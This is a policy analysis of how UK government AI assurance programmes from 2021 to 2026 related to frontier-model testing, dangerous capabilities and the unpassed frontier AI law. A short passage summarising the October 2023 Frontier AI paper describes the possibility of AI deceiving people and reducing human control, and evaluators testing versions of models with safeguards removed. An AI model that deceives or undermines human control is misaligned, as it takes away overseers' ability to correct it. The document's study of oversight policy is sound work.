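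The researchers propose a system card, a structured document that the supplier and the agency fill in together before the agency uses the system. It covers law, the supply chain, performance, security and ethics, and has space for the results of any red teaming. The researchers also propose contract clauses requiring suppliers to share information, and continued checks once the system is in use. They concede that the method takes a lot of expertise and staff time, and that suppliers may be reluctant to share everything.

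The method would suit a frontier model better than most techniques in the portfolio, because it brings evidence from many kinds of test into one document and gives the buyer some power to demand that evidence. But "national security" here refers to the customer, and the framework is for checking that a system is safe, lawful and reliable enough for an agency to use. A test for dangerous capabilities would measure what a hostile user could do with the same model. A supplier could record the results on the card, but the framework does not provide a method for testing this.

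### Is there any test for a dangerous capability?

None of the thirteen entries describes testing the model itself for such a capability, regardless of the product it is part of. The most serious harm that any of the four language-model entries addresses is a bad answer to a suicidal patient. Such an answer could lead to the patient's death, but like the harms in the 2021 roadmap, it would affect one person at a time.

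The portfolio does include some of the relevant skills. *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques* describes how Advai feeds an AI system hostile or unusual inputs until it fails, then advises the customer to stay within the limits it has found. Testers of dangerous capabilities also try to push a model past its normal behaviour, but they are looking for harmful things it can do well, whereas Advai is looking for the point at which a system stops working well.

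Holistic AI's *Audits* (2023) shows the same gap. Customers choose from five types of risk: bias, privacy, efficacy, robustness and explainability. Efficacy is the risk that a system underperforms in its intended use. None of the five covers the risk that a system performs very well in an unintended use, and customers would have little reason to order a check for that if one were available.

The other 62 entries might include a test for a dangerous capability, but the search filters would not help a company find one.

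### What volunteers can show about a market

Contributors choose whether to submit, and a free listing on a government website is useful publicity. Their entries are good evidence that a technique exists and that a firm thinks it can sell or promote it, but not of how many customers buy it or how well it works. More than 500 firms in the UK offer AI assurance, according to Government Transformation's *How AI assurance could transform government operations*, so the portfolio would cover a small minority of them even if every entry came from a different firm.

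The entries show that demand affects which assurance services companies offer. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, has led to at least two entries on bias audits, one from FairNow and one from Holistic AI. An ordinary business that buys a chatbot has no comparable reason to pay for a biological weapons test.

Assurers also do not seem to have agreed on how to test language models. FairNow and Resaro both look for bias by race and gender, but they measure it differently, so a buyer could not compare their results. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) likewise found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc.

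The portfolio is unlikely to include some kinds of assurance because of who submits the case studies. Computer Weekly's *CDEI publishes portfolio of AI assurance techniques* noted that the first case studies left out adversarial auditing, in which outsiders investigate a system without much help from its owner. Eticas, a Barcelona firm, uses this approach because developers often won't agree to a full audit. It could be valuable for general-purpose models, whose developers guard them closely, but it is hard to present as a success story with a satisfied client because companies don't welcome it.

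The market also includes work that none of the thirteen entries reflects. In April 2024 DSIT, the department that ran the portfolio, announced that it had awarded a contract for *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024), so at least one customer was paying outsiders to attack AI models.

According to the OECD's *About the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, one purpose of the collection was to help governments find gaps in the supply of assurance services. A technique's absence from the collection is weak evidence of such a gap. Perhaps no private firm tests for dangerous capabilities, or perhaps firms do so under confidentiality agreements that prevent them from publishing a case study. To find out, officials would have to ask the firms and the developers who might hire them.

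## Where did the government write about dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risk?

While CDEI was building its assurance programme, other officials were writing about weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. They did so in a national strategy, a white paper and several documents for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They mostly expected developers or governments to check the most capable models and only occasionally mentioned private assurers.

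### The National AI Strategy, September 2021

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), which commissioned CDEI's roadmap, has a passage on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The government was wary of predictions, noting that AI's promised breakthroughs had stayed "about 20 years away" since the 1950s, and said its first concern was the systems that already existed. But it took a "firm stance" that Britain should treat AGI as a serious possibility and steer the technology in a "human-aligned direction", meaning towards AI that does what people intend.

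The strategy returns to the subject near its end, two pages after the section on assurance. That section describes assurance as a way to find out whether systems are fair, comply with standards and work as intended, and as an industry in which Britain's legal and professional services could do well. The section on long-term risk covers AGI with the wrong goals, attacks on critical infrastructure and unsafe future versions of AI, but does not mention assurance.

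The strategy's list of actions also separates assurance from severe risk. The second action is CDEI's assurance roadmap, which was due within three months and which CDEI delivered on time. Actnine and ten cover severe risk. Under these, the Office for AI, which was then the government's AI policy team, would coordinate work on assessing long-term risks, and officials would work with defence and security bodies and leading researchers on preventing catastrophes. The timetable places the work on catastrophic risk in its longest-term category, twelve months and beyond.

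Nobody was told to test a model. This was a reasonable place to start because the government was still asking what technical expertise it had, but the roadmap was not required to consider catastrophic risk.

### The white paper, March 2023

When CDEI launched the roadmap, it said it would work with the Office for AI to build assurance into a coming white paper on regulation. The UK government published the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), on 29 March, more than a year later than planned and four months after ChatGPT's release.

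The central idea of the 2023 white paper "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" is to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology. Existing regulators would apply five principles within their own fields, because the same chatbot poses very different risks when it summarises an article and when it gives medical advice.

Officials acknowledged that foundation models fit this scheme badly. They wrote that large language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one model could quickly affect every product built on it. CDEI had overlooked this correlated risk in 2021. Even so, the government thought it premature to regulate foundation models specifically, and warned that putting too much responsibility on their developers would hamper innovation. It also raised the possibility of tracking the computing power used to train them, perhaps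 with a legal duty to report models above a certain size.

One paragraph of the white paper connects foundation models to assurance. A few organisations supply the models and many more businesses build on them, so the government saw an important role for assurance techniques and technical standards in keeping companies along the supply chain accountable. For example, a bank that buys a chatbot built on another company's model needs some evidence about that model, and needs to know who is responsible if it fails. The paragraph does not connect assurance to dangerous capabilities. The paper's short list of assurance techniques also leaves out red teaming, as CDEI's roadmap had.

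The white paper discusses catastrophic risk in a different part, on a proposed central risk team inside government. The team would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risk from AGI and AI-related biosecurity risks. If a serious risk fell outside every regulator's remit, the team would suggest how to close the gap. It would gather knowledge from industry and universities, but officials did not propose that it test models.

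The white paper also mentions a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which it presents mainly as a way to build British capability and benefit from the technology. That June, the same month CDEI opened its portfolio, the government appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce and gave it the job of researching AI safety. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute.

### The discussion paper, October 2023

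As part of the government's preparations for the Bletchley summit, its science office, GO-Science, consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 for a paper on frontier AI and its dangerous capabilities.

The UK government published *Frontier AI*, a longer discussion paper on capabilities and risks, in October. It describes what could go wrong in more detail than the other papers, though it was not a statement of policy. It sorts the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control.

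On misuse, officials reported that models could give some help with laboratory work, but it was unclear whether they helped more than a web search because studies had not compared the two. They thought the help available to cyberattackers was limited but likely to grow. An AI could cause loss of control through its own actions only if it was both disposed to reduce human control and able to do so despite people's countermeasures. Officials saw early signs of relevant abilities, such as deception in simple games, but no system that could survive and copy itself across the internet. They called catastrophic loss of control a "hotly disputed" risk. These findings describe the models of 2023 and are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

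The discussion of testing has dated less. Officials wrote that safety testing of frontier models was ad hoc and had no established standards. Developers could not work out a model's behaviour by inspecting its billions of internal numbers, and testers could try only a fraction of possible inputs. Users could also make a finished model more capable with better prompts, new tools or a little extra training.

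The paper also argues that developers may spend too little on safety, much as polluters do when they don't pay for the damage, because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on society rather than on its developer. The same problem affects a market for assurance, because few customers would pay to protect strangers. Officials did not make this point about assurance, but it is a serious difficulty for any plan that relies on ordinary demand to fund tests of frontier models.

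They wrote that outside assurance of models, before and after release, was an important way to manage risk. They added that the government had little capacity for it and that building a mature assurance ecosystem would take more work. The footnote to that remark cites CDEI's 2021 roadmap.

No earlier paper in the series had connected frontier risk and the assurance programme so directly. But the connection is limited to one remark and a footnote in a long paper, and the roadmap it cites contains nothing about general-purpose models.

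### A guide to checking frontier models

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, sets out nine kinds of safety practice. The government described it as a menu for a very small number of leading companies, with nothing in it compulsory.

Under one of these, "responsible capability scaling", a developer would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The government wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. To use invented examples, "gives too much help with cyberattacks" would be too vague, but two testers could agree on whether a model "breaks into at least 5 of 20 test networks without human help".

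Thresholds like these would supply the criteria that CDEI considered essential to assurance and that general-purpose models lacked. But somebody still has to justify choosing 5 networks rather than 2 or 10, as with the 80% threshold in the CV audit. The government suggested that developers consult outsiders and officials, but left the decision to the developers. It also admitted that evaluation was too immature for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk.

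Another practice is to let independent evaluators examine a model, especially before release. Here the government was much more specific about access than CDEI had been in 2021. The paper recommends giving evaluators:

- enough time, with more for riskier or more complex models;
- the means to train the model further;
- a version without its safeguards;
- access, where possible, to the other software in the finished product.

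The version without safeguards matters because a released model may refuse dangerous requests. An evaluator who sees only refusals cannot tell what the model would do for someone who bypassed its safeguards, or who stole the model and removed them.

This is close to a specification for third-party assurance of frontier models, though the government did not present it as one. The government called the third-party audit market "nascent" and expected it to grow as more companies gave evaluators access. The independent evaluators could presumably be firms, academics or a public body. But for tests that touched on national security, the government suggested secure premises and security-cleared officials, which ordinary assurance firms would find hard to provide.

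Before the summit, the government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. According to its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so.

### The Bletchley summit, November 2023

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration. The signatories said the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing, and that governments should develop public sector capability. The declaration does not mention assurance.

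A smaller group met the next day to discuss testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from that session, lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, but not China. The group agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models, and the governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outside evaluations took place. That wording allows for private evaluators, but Britain chose to do much of the work itself. A minister said in a statement to the UK Parliament that the new AI Safety Institute would build the public sector's ability to test models.

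### Why general-purpose systems strained the regime

The government published its response to the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024, the day CDEI took its new name. The response and the white paper are easily confused because both are called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. In the response, ministers accepted that the most capable general-purpose systems challenge their approach to regulation.

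The government argued that a regime focused on how AI is used could miss serious risks from highly capable general-purpose systems and leave their developers unaccountable. British rules usually apply when an organisation puts AI to use. Regulators already oversee banks, hospitals and employers, and can ask them about the AI they use. But a highly capable general-purpose system has so many uses that no single regulator covers them all, and some risks may fall outside every regulator's remit. The organisation using the system may also struggle to identify or fix a problem that began in training.

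If a hospital runs a chatbot on a frontier model, a health regulator can ask for evidence that the chatbot's medical advice is sound, but has no reason to ask whether the model could help someone design a pathogen. If the model had that ability, the hospital could not retrain it.

Much of this was already in the March 2023 white paper, in which the government called specific action on foundation models premature. Ten months later it was not yet ready to legislate, but it thought every country would eventually need AI legislation, and it examined the case for new duties on the few companies that develop the most capable systems. It suggested that the computing power used in training and scores on capability tests could help identify which systems to cover.

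The same reasoning applies to an auditor the hospital hires, but the government did not make this connection. It discussed assurance separately, as one of the tools that help organisations apply the five principles. For frontier models, it relied on developers' voluntary measures and testing by the Institute.

### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were announced on 21 May 2024 at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. In them, 16 companies from several countries promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, where appropriate, during training. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish their plans before the next summit, in France. If a company could not keep a model's risk below its own threshold, it would not develop or release the model.

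These promises turned much of the October 2023 menu into public but voluntary commitments. Developers were again the main evaluators of their own models. Companies agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by independent third parties and their home governments, and to explain what part outsiders played, if any. A company could therefore honour the commitments without hiring an assurance firm.

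Companies' own policies were similarly cautious about outside checks. An early version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, compared three of these policies. All three developers intended to explore accountability mechanisms such as oversight by third parties or boards, which is much weaker than promising to allow outside examination.

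### When did the two lines of policy separate?

The government already handled assurance and long-term AI risk separately in September 2021, when the National AI Strategy assigned the assurance roadmap to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and long-term risk to the Office for AI. In November 2023, the government created the AI Safety Institute as a permanent body to test frontier models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology called it the first state-backed body focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest.

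| Document | Who was to check the most capable models | Link to assurance |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Strategy, September 2021 | Nobody; officials would study long-term risks | Commissions the roadmap as a separate action |
| White paper, March 2023 | Nobody, for dangerous capabilities; a central team would monitor severe risks | Recommends assurance where businesses build on foundation models |
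| *Frontier AI*, October 2023 | Outside assurers, though the government had little capacity of its own | Cites CDEI's roadmap |
| *Emerging processes*, October 2023 | Developers and independent evaluators, with cleared officials for some security tests | Expects the audit market to grow |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Developers, while governments built their own capability | None |
| Consultation response, February 2024 | Developers and the Institute | Discusses assurance separately |
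| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Developers, taking outside evaluations into account as appropriate | Mentions independent evaluators but not the UK programme |

Until early 2024, government papers on regulation or frontier AI sometimes referred to assurance, but CDEI did not take up the concerns they raised in the roadmap or on the portfolio's main page. The roadmap was published before most of these papers, although the strategy that commissioned it had included catastrophic risk in the same list of actions. CDEI could have drawn on the white paper for the portfolio, which it launched ten weeks later and organised around the white paper's five principles, but it did not use the paragraph that recommended assurance for foundation models.

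## What did the two assurance documents of 2024 say about frontier AI?

DSIT's February 2024 assurance guidance mentions existential risk in half a sentence and covers frontier AI in a short box, which names the new AI Safety Institute as the body working on the problem. Its November 2024 market report doesn't mention existential risk, but it repeats a government promise to regulate the few companies that make the most powerful systems. In December 2026 the government still had no bill to do this.

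### Existential risk in half a sentence

The *Introduction to AI assurance* came out on 12 February 2024, six days after ministers accepted that highly capable general-purpose systems challenged their approach to regulation. In the executive summary, DSIT mentions "notable debate about the potential existential risks to humanity", then turns to "significant, and more immediate, concerns" about bias, loss of privacy and job losses.

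DSIT says that people debate the risk of extinction and have concerns about bias, privacy and jobs. It calls the concerns "more immediate", which describes their timing but not their size or likelihood. A more distant risk can still need early work if it is large or takes years to prepare for. The wording suits most of the intended readers, who could check a recruitment tool for bias next month but could do nothing about human extinction.

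A bigger problem is that the sentence omits risks that don't threaten humanity's existence but have little to do with bias, privacy or jobs, such as a criminal using a model to help shut down a hospital's computers. The government had discussed this kind of misuse in its paper on frontier AI less than four months earlier.

### GPT-4 as an example

DSIT used GPT-4 and ChatGPT to explain the difference between a model and a system, and put both kinds within the scope of assurance, so in principle an assurer could examine the model GPT-4 as well as the ChatGPT system.

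DSIT did not follow this up. It described models as a way to analyse, explain, predict or control "the properties of real-world systems", which fits a weather forecasting model better than one that writes poetry or malware on request. It advised making sure that models and systems work as intended, give accurate outputs and avoid unwanted bias. These checks can miss a dangerous capability, because an accuracy test would count correct instructions for breaking into a network as a success.

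DSIT mentions GPT-4 and ChatGPT only as passing examples. In the executive summary, DSIT also cites ChatGPT as a reason for excitement about AI and calls it a large language model, although by DSIT's own definition ChatGPT is a system that uses one.

### The first handover

The box on frontier AI has three short paragraphs. DSIT begins by saying that assurance is "also relevant" at the frontier, and then that the Bletchley Declaration recommended assurance measures to firms, including safety testing and evaluations of potentially harmful capabilities. The declaration does not use the word "assurance", but DSIT's description is fair, since testing a model for harmful capabilities fits DSIT's definition of assurance well.

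In the last paragraph, DSIT writes that the Institute is developing the "sociotechnical infrastructure" needed to identify risks from advanced AI, which presumably means both the tests and the people and organisations to run them. The Institute would also offer new tools to reduce those risks, support regulation and so expand the assurance ecosystem.

DSIT gave private assurers no part in this work, though it did not exclude them. None of the five steps the guidance recommends to organisations concerns frontier models, and its further reading list includes nothing from the AI Safety Institute. The guidance also describes seven kinds of organisation in the assurance ecosystem and gives an example of each. The example for government is DSIT's own assurance programme, and the example for research bodies is the Alan Turing Institute. The AI Safety Institute is not among the examples. A company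 that had built a product on a frontier model would learn from the box that somebody was studying the model, but not how to find the results.

### Six examples with known uses

The worked examples show more clearly which AI DSIT expected its readers to have.

| Technique | Example | Who checks | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An education platform that wants to personalise videos | Its own staff | Possible effects on reputation, safety, revenue and users |
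| Impact assessment | A waste company with a new sorting system | The company, with a public toolkit | Effects on the environment, fairness, transparency and inclusivity |
| Bias audit | A company that sifts job applicants | An outside auditor | Whether the tool favours some groups |
| Compliance audit | A manufacturer that wants to sell abroad | An outside firm | Whether it follows its own policies and each market's rules |
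| Conformity assessment | A large technology company | An accredited certification body | Whether its products meet a standard |
| Formal verification | A bank with an updated mortgage model | A consultancy | Whether the model meets key requirements |

DSIT does not say what the technology company's products do, but it gives every other AI system in its examples a specific use or setting. None of the examples mentions a general-purpose model.

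The mortgage example shows why knowing a model's use matters. DSIT does not list the bank's requirements, but one might be that raising an applicant's income, with everything else unchanged, never turns an approval into a refusal. A mathematician can state this precisely and, for some models, prove it. Nobody can do the same for a requirement that a model "never gives substantial help with a biological weapon", because what counts as substantial help depends on what the person asking already knows.

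Risk assessment comes closest to covering dangerous capabilities. DSIT says it can include the risk that people will use a technology "for misinformation or other malicious purposes", and a model developer could count weapons among those purposes. But the only method described is the education platform's, in which staff share their concerns in a workshop and questionnaires, and internal auditors then try to quantify the risks. This could identify concerns about a frontier model, but someone would still have to test the model.

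DSIT also advised companies to apply fewer assurance techniques to low-risk uses and more to high-risk ones. This can overlook risks from the underlying model, since a harmless product can run on a powerful one. CDEI's 2021 example of a low-risk chatbot had the same weakness.

### The research behind the November report

*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* came out on 6 November 2024, after a change of government. It draws on four pieces of research, which DSIT published in three annexes.

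| Research | Carried out by | Participants or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Economic analysis | Frontier Economics, a consultancy | Firms that supply AI assurance in the UK |
| Online survey | DG Cities, a consultancy | 1,347 business leaders in 7 industries |
| Interviews | DG Cities | 30 senior business leaders in driverless vehicles, finance and recruitment |
| Focus groups | Thinks, a research agency | 35 members of the public |

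Most of this work predated the report. A notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, records a £159,725 contract with Frontier Economics that ran from November 2023 to March 2024, apparently for the market analysis. An Imperial College London report on AI security dates the finished analysis to May 2024 and credits it to Sarah Snelson and Vladislava Bar-Katz. DG Cities finished its study in June. The new government announced its plan for binding rules in July, so neither study could take account of it.

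Frontier Economics estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people and adding about £1.01 billion to the economy. There were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified businesses, 33 companies that used AI and did the assurance in-house, and only 84 assurance specialists. The specialists accounted for £360 million of the £1.01 billion. An official study in 2023 had found 17 specialists. DSIT took the increase as a sign of rapid growth, but the two studies may have counted firms differently.

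Developers were the largest group of suppliers, at 43% of firms. DSIT thought this might be because developers could see how their models were made and outsiders could not. It also found that focus group members did not trust checks that came only from a developer with a profit motive.

DSIT said the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years, and could pass that figure if the remaining barriers were dealt with. Reaching £6.53 billion would take growth of a little under 20% a year for more than a decade, so the figure is better read as an illustration than as a forecast. None of the figures separates work on frontier models from other work, and readers cannot tell whether any of the 524 firms tests for dangerous capabilities.

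*Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, Frontier Economics' own summary of the study, lists four reasons why the market was smaller than it could be. One is "positive externalities", meaning benefits that go to people other than the buyer. The October 2023 discussion paper had raised the same problem with developers' spending on safety.

To address these barriers, Frontier Economics suggested giving companies incentives to use assurance, supporting research and raising awareness. In the main text of the November report, DSIT blamed weak demand mostly on poor understanding and did not mention externalities.

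### Who had heard of red teaming?

DG Cities' *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024) reports what percentage of the business leaders were familiar with each technique. Risk assessment was the most familiar, at 98%, followed by performance testing and compliance audits, both at 94%. Fewer knew of bias audits (62%), conformity assessment (61%) and model cards (37%), which are documents describing a model and its limits. Red teaming was the least familiar, at 35%.

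High familiarity with risk assessment does not mean much, because companies also assess risks such as fires and bad debts. Houghton and King found that respondents mostly recognised terms from established business practice. The survey also measured familiarity rather than use, and covered industries such as manufacturing and retail. A survey of frontier developers would surely have produced a different result for red teaming.

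The survey is still useful evidence about demand. Most of the ordinary customers an assurance market depends on did not know about red teaming, so few were likely to ask for it. They would not have learned about it from DSIT's guidance, which came out four months before the survey results and does not include red teaming or model cards among the techniques it describes.

The interviews and focus groups had a similar bias towards familiar products. Leaders in the vehicle industry talked about safety, and those in finance and recruitment about fairness. Members of the public worried about physical and psychological harm, job losses and a loss of human connection. One was alarmed that a medical system at a GP surgery might give a wrong diagnosis. DSIT concluded that both businesses and the public thought about too narrow a range of risks. But it does not report asking anyone about cyberattacks,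 weapons or loss of control, and the examples in its executive summary are just as narrow. It lists bias, privacy and job losses, which are the February examples without existential risk.

### Powerful models in the November report

As in the 2021 roadmap, the word "frontier" appears in the text only in the name of Frontier Economics. The words "existential", "catastrophic" and "dangerous" do not appear. Three passages are still relevant to frontier AI.

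DSIT reported that the government planned to impose legal duties on the few firms that make the most powerful AI. The rules would build on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul and strengthen the Institute's role. DSIT put this plan in its section on demand for assurance, which makes sense because New York's law on hiring tools had already created demand for bias audits. But DSIT did not say whether companies would have to hire an outside assurer or deal only with the Institute, and it did not name the risks the rules were meant to reduce.

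A box on public-facing models goes further than anything in the February guidance. In it, DSIT called external scrutiny of social media platforms and public language models "critical" and said independent assurance had an important role in holding them to account. It wanted outside researchers to have data that would help them understand the "capabilities and controllability" of models. The mention of controllability is the closest the report comes to the loss of control discussed at Bletchley.

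DSIT saw privacy-enhancing technologies as a way to provide access, because they let outsiders learn something from data without seeing all of it. For example, a researcher might send a question to a company's computers and receive only a total or an average. DSIT's examples of work in this area were the Institute's partnership with OpenMined, which develops such tools, and the Christchurch Call, an international effort against terrorist content online.

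These technologies can help overcome a company's objection that an audit would expose its secrets, but they are less useful when the company does not want to be audited at all. Elsewhere in the report, DSIT acknowledged that outside firms could not produce suitable assurance tools without access to models and cooperation from developers. It proposed no requirement for developers to cooperate, unless the promised law was going to include one.

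The remaining passage describes one of DSIT's four actions to expand the market. DSIT said that RTA and the Institute would work together on assurance research, development and adoption, because advances in AI required new ways to evaluate it. The government would also put more money into stimulating the assurance market and into the Institute's systemic safety grants, which fund research on protecting society and its infrastructure from AI risks. DSIT gave no amounts, but a UK government press release from the same day, *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*, says researchers could receive up to £200,000 from the grants programme.

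The other three actions were an online platform for businesses, a roadmap for third-party assurance and a tool to explain terminology. DSIT promised the roadmap by the end of 2024 but published it in September 2025.

### From neighbour to partner

In February, DSIT described the Institute as a separate body that would study advanced AI and eventually supply tools to others. By November, the Institute was RTA's research partner and a source of grants, and it would have a stronger role in overseeing the largest developers if the law passed.

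This brought the Institute closer to the assurance market, but the November text put less emphasis on frontier risk than the February one. The February box referred directly to harmful capabilities of frontier models. In the November passage on joint work, DSIT wrote only about new techniques for AI whose capabilities were advancing, which could mean red teaming a frontier model or a better way to test a chatbot for bias. The passage committed the two bodies to cooperate but did not make either responsible for a particular risk.

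The press release separates the two subjects further. The government describes assurance as a way to help British businesses, particularly with fairness, transparency and privacy. It presents the Institute as part of Britain's international role and announces the Institute's agreement with Singapore. The release does not mention the joint work with RTA.

### A questionnaire for small firms

On the day it published the November report, DSIT began a consultation on AI Management Essentials, a free questionnaire that companies could use to check how well they managed AI. The questionnaire drew on an international standard, the EU's AI Act and an American risk framework.

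DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024) says that any organisation that developed or used AI could fill in the questionnaire, but that it was mainly meant for start-ups and other small and medium-sized firms. It would assess a company's internal processes, not its products. DSIT again referred companies developing the most advanced systems elsewhere, this time to a separate reporting framework that the OECD was preparing for the G7 countries rather than to the Institute.

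The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool* is a questionnaire with ten sections and no question about general-purpose models or dangerous capabilities. A frontier developer could still have completed it. One question is whether a company has set risk thresholds at which it would have to stop developing or using its systems. Sixteen companies had promised something similar in Seoul. But a company could answer "yes, for all" to this question whatever its thresholds were, and nobody would check its answer.

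The questionnaire covers general-purpose models mainly as something a company buys. It asks companies that use pre-trained systems whether they have records of all the data used in training, and whether they have checked that data for bias. A small firm with a product built on GPT-4 would have had to answer "not for any" to the question about records, because OpenAI has not published them. The firm could have improved its answer only by switching to another model.

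Respondents to the consultation raised this problem. The government's reply, DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), records their complaints that customers often cannot see how a supplier trained its models or what data it used. DSIT received 65 responses, most of them favourable. An overwhelming majority agreed that companies would manage AI better if they had to complete the questionnaire before selling AI to the government, an idea DSIT had been considering.

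Even so, DSIT announced on 6 February 2026, fifteen months after the consultation opened, that it would not publish the tool. It accepted that the scope had been "too broad", because one set of questions could not suit companies of every size and type. Any replacement would focus on smaller firms that use AI. That is a sensible way to help those firms, but it makes the guidance less relevant to the companies that make general-purpose models.

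### What became of the promised law?

The government had promised the binding rules in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for the coming session of Parliament. But the law firm Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* noted that the background papers for the speech listed no legislation specifically on AI. It also mentioned persistent rumours that the previous government had been preparing a law to make leading developers' voluntary safety commitments compulsory.

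The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, did not include an AI bill either. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* (2026), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called AI legislation "conspicuously absent". DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026) said the government had chosen to deal with AI through reforms in particular sectors. These included new powers to let businesses test products under controlled conditions, which could help a company launch an AI tool but would place no duty on frontier model developers.

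The government came closer to its promise in October 2026, though in a different way. In a critical comment piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reported that it had proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith described the clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. This could help with access, which DSIT had identified as a problem in 2024, but a power to inspect models would not itself set rules for how safe they must be.

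On 18 November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The report points out that the Institute is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation, so it is not guaranteed to see a model before release. The committee listed ten gaps, including the absence of legal powers to access models and a lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. It also thought Britain could become a leading exporter of AI assurance.

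Twelve days later Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister, told senior MPs that humans must stay in control of AI and set out four principles for an international agreement, including independent verification. In the transcript that the committee's chair published, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies to check how they manage risks. But the official statement from the same day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), only offers companies the Institute's help with independent evaluation. It also says that the government will pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and describes duties for essential services, data centres and IT providers, but doesn't mention powers over AI developers.

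When MPs asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that agreement on international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government had set no timetable for a bill. The government hoped to reach the international agreement at a G20 summit in November 2027, more than three years after the original promise, although Burnham accepted that some safeguards might be needed sooner. Khan (2026) objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws."

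## How does the 2025 roadmap divide the work between private assurers and the AI Security Institute?

DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025 assigns security risks from advanced AI to the AI Security Institute and leaves most of the rest to private assurers, including other risks from very capable systems that companies deploy. The government has not yet delivered its promised law on frontier AI, so its plans for independent assurance depend on money, training and persuasion. DSIT promised an £11 million fund to support these plans, but by December 2026 the government had committed nearly that much to a single research centre and appeared to have made no grants to assurance firms.

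### Four problems and four actions

DSIT names four problems that hold back independent assurers, and pairs each with an action.

| Problem | What DSIT found | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Customers cannot easily tell a good assurer from a bad one | A consortium to build an assurance profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics |
| Skills | Firms struggle to hire people who know machine learning, law and standards, and nobody has settled what mix the job needs | A framework of skills and competencies |
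| Information access | Companies often will not or cannot show assurers what they need to see | A map of the information that each type of assurance requires, leading to best-practice guidelines |
| Innovation | Assurers and developers have few places to do research together, and investors have little incentive to pay for it | An £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund |

The evidence on assurance quality is worrying. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. DSIT also found that no existing AI assurance certificate came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service.

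The consortium is responsible for, or helps with, the first three actions, and none of the four requires developers to do anything. DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), a statement to Parliament on the day of publication, leaves out the work on information access.

Imperial College London found shortages of information and skills similar to those DSIT describes among firms that assure AI for defence and security bodies, but it also blamed unclear regulatory guidance and a lack of long-term funding. DSIT's four problems do not include regulation or weak demand, although DSIT had discussed weak demand in its November 2024 report.

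### Certifying people instead of methods or firms

DSIT considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance. A professional body could certify or register individual assurers, much as other bodies register dentists. A certification body could put a quality mark on a process, such as a method for auditing bias. Or UKAS could accredit firms after checking that they work competently and impartially.

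DSIT chose to start with individuals, mainly because the alternatives depend on technical standards that are new or missing. To certify a bias audit, for instance, somebody has to decide what a correct bias audit is. In the hypothetical audit of a recruitment tool, two reasonable measures of fairness led to opposite conclusions. DSIT feared that a quality mark would make people think experts agreed when they did not.

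Process certificates can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, approval takes six months to a year on average, and an AI developer may have replaced its model by then.

Firms are difficult to accredit because their services differ so much that one set of requirements would hardly fit them all. UKAS has made progress with one narrow service, certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. In September 2025, UKAS reported that seven certification bodies were close to accreditation and another 12 were applying. These bodies check a company's management system, so a frontier developer could earn a certificate without anyone testing its models.

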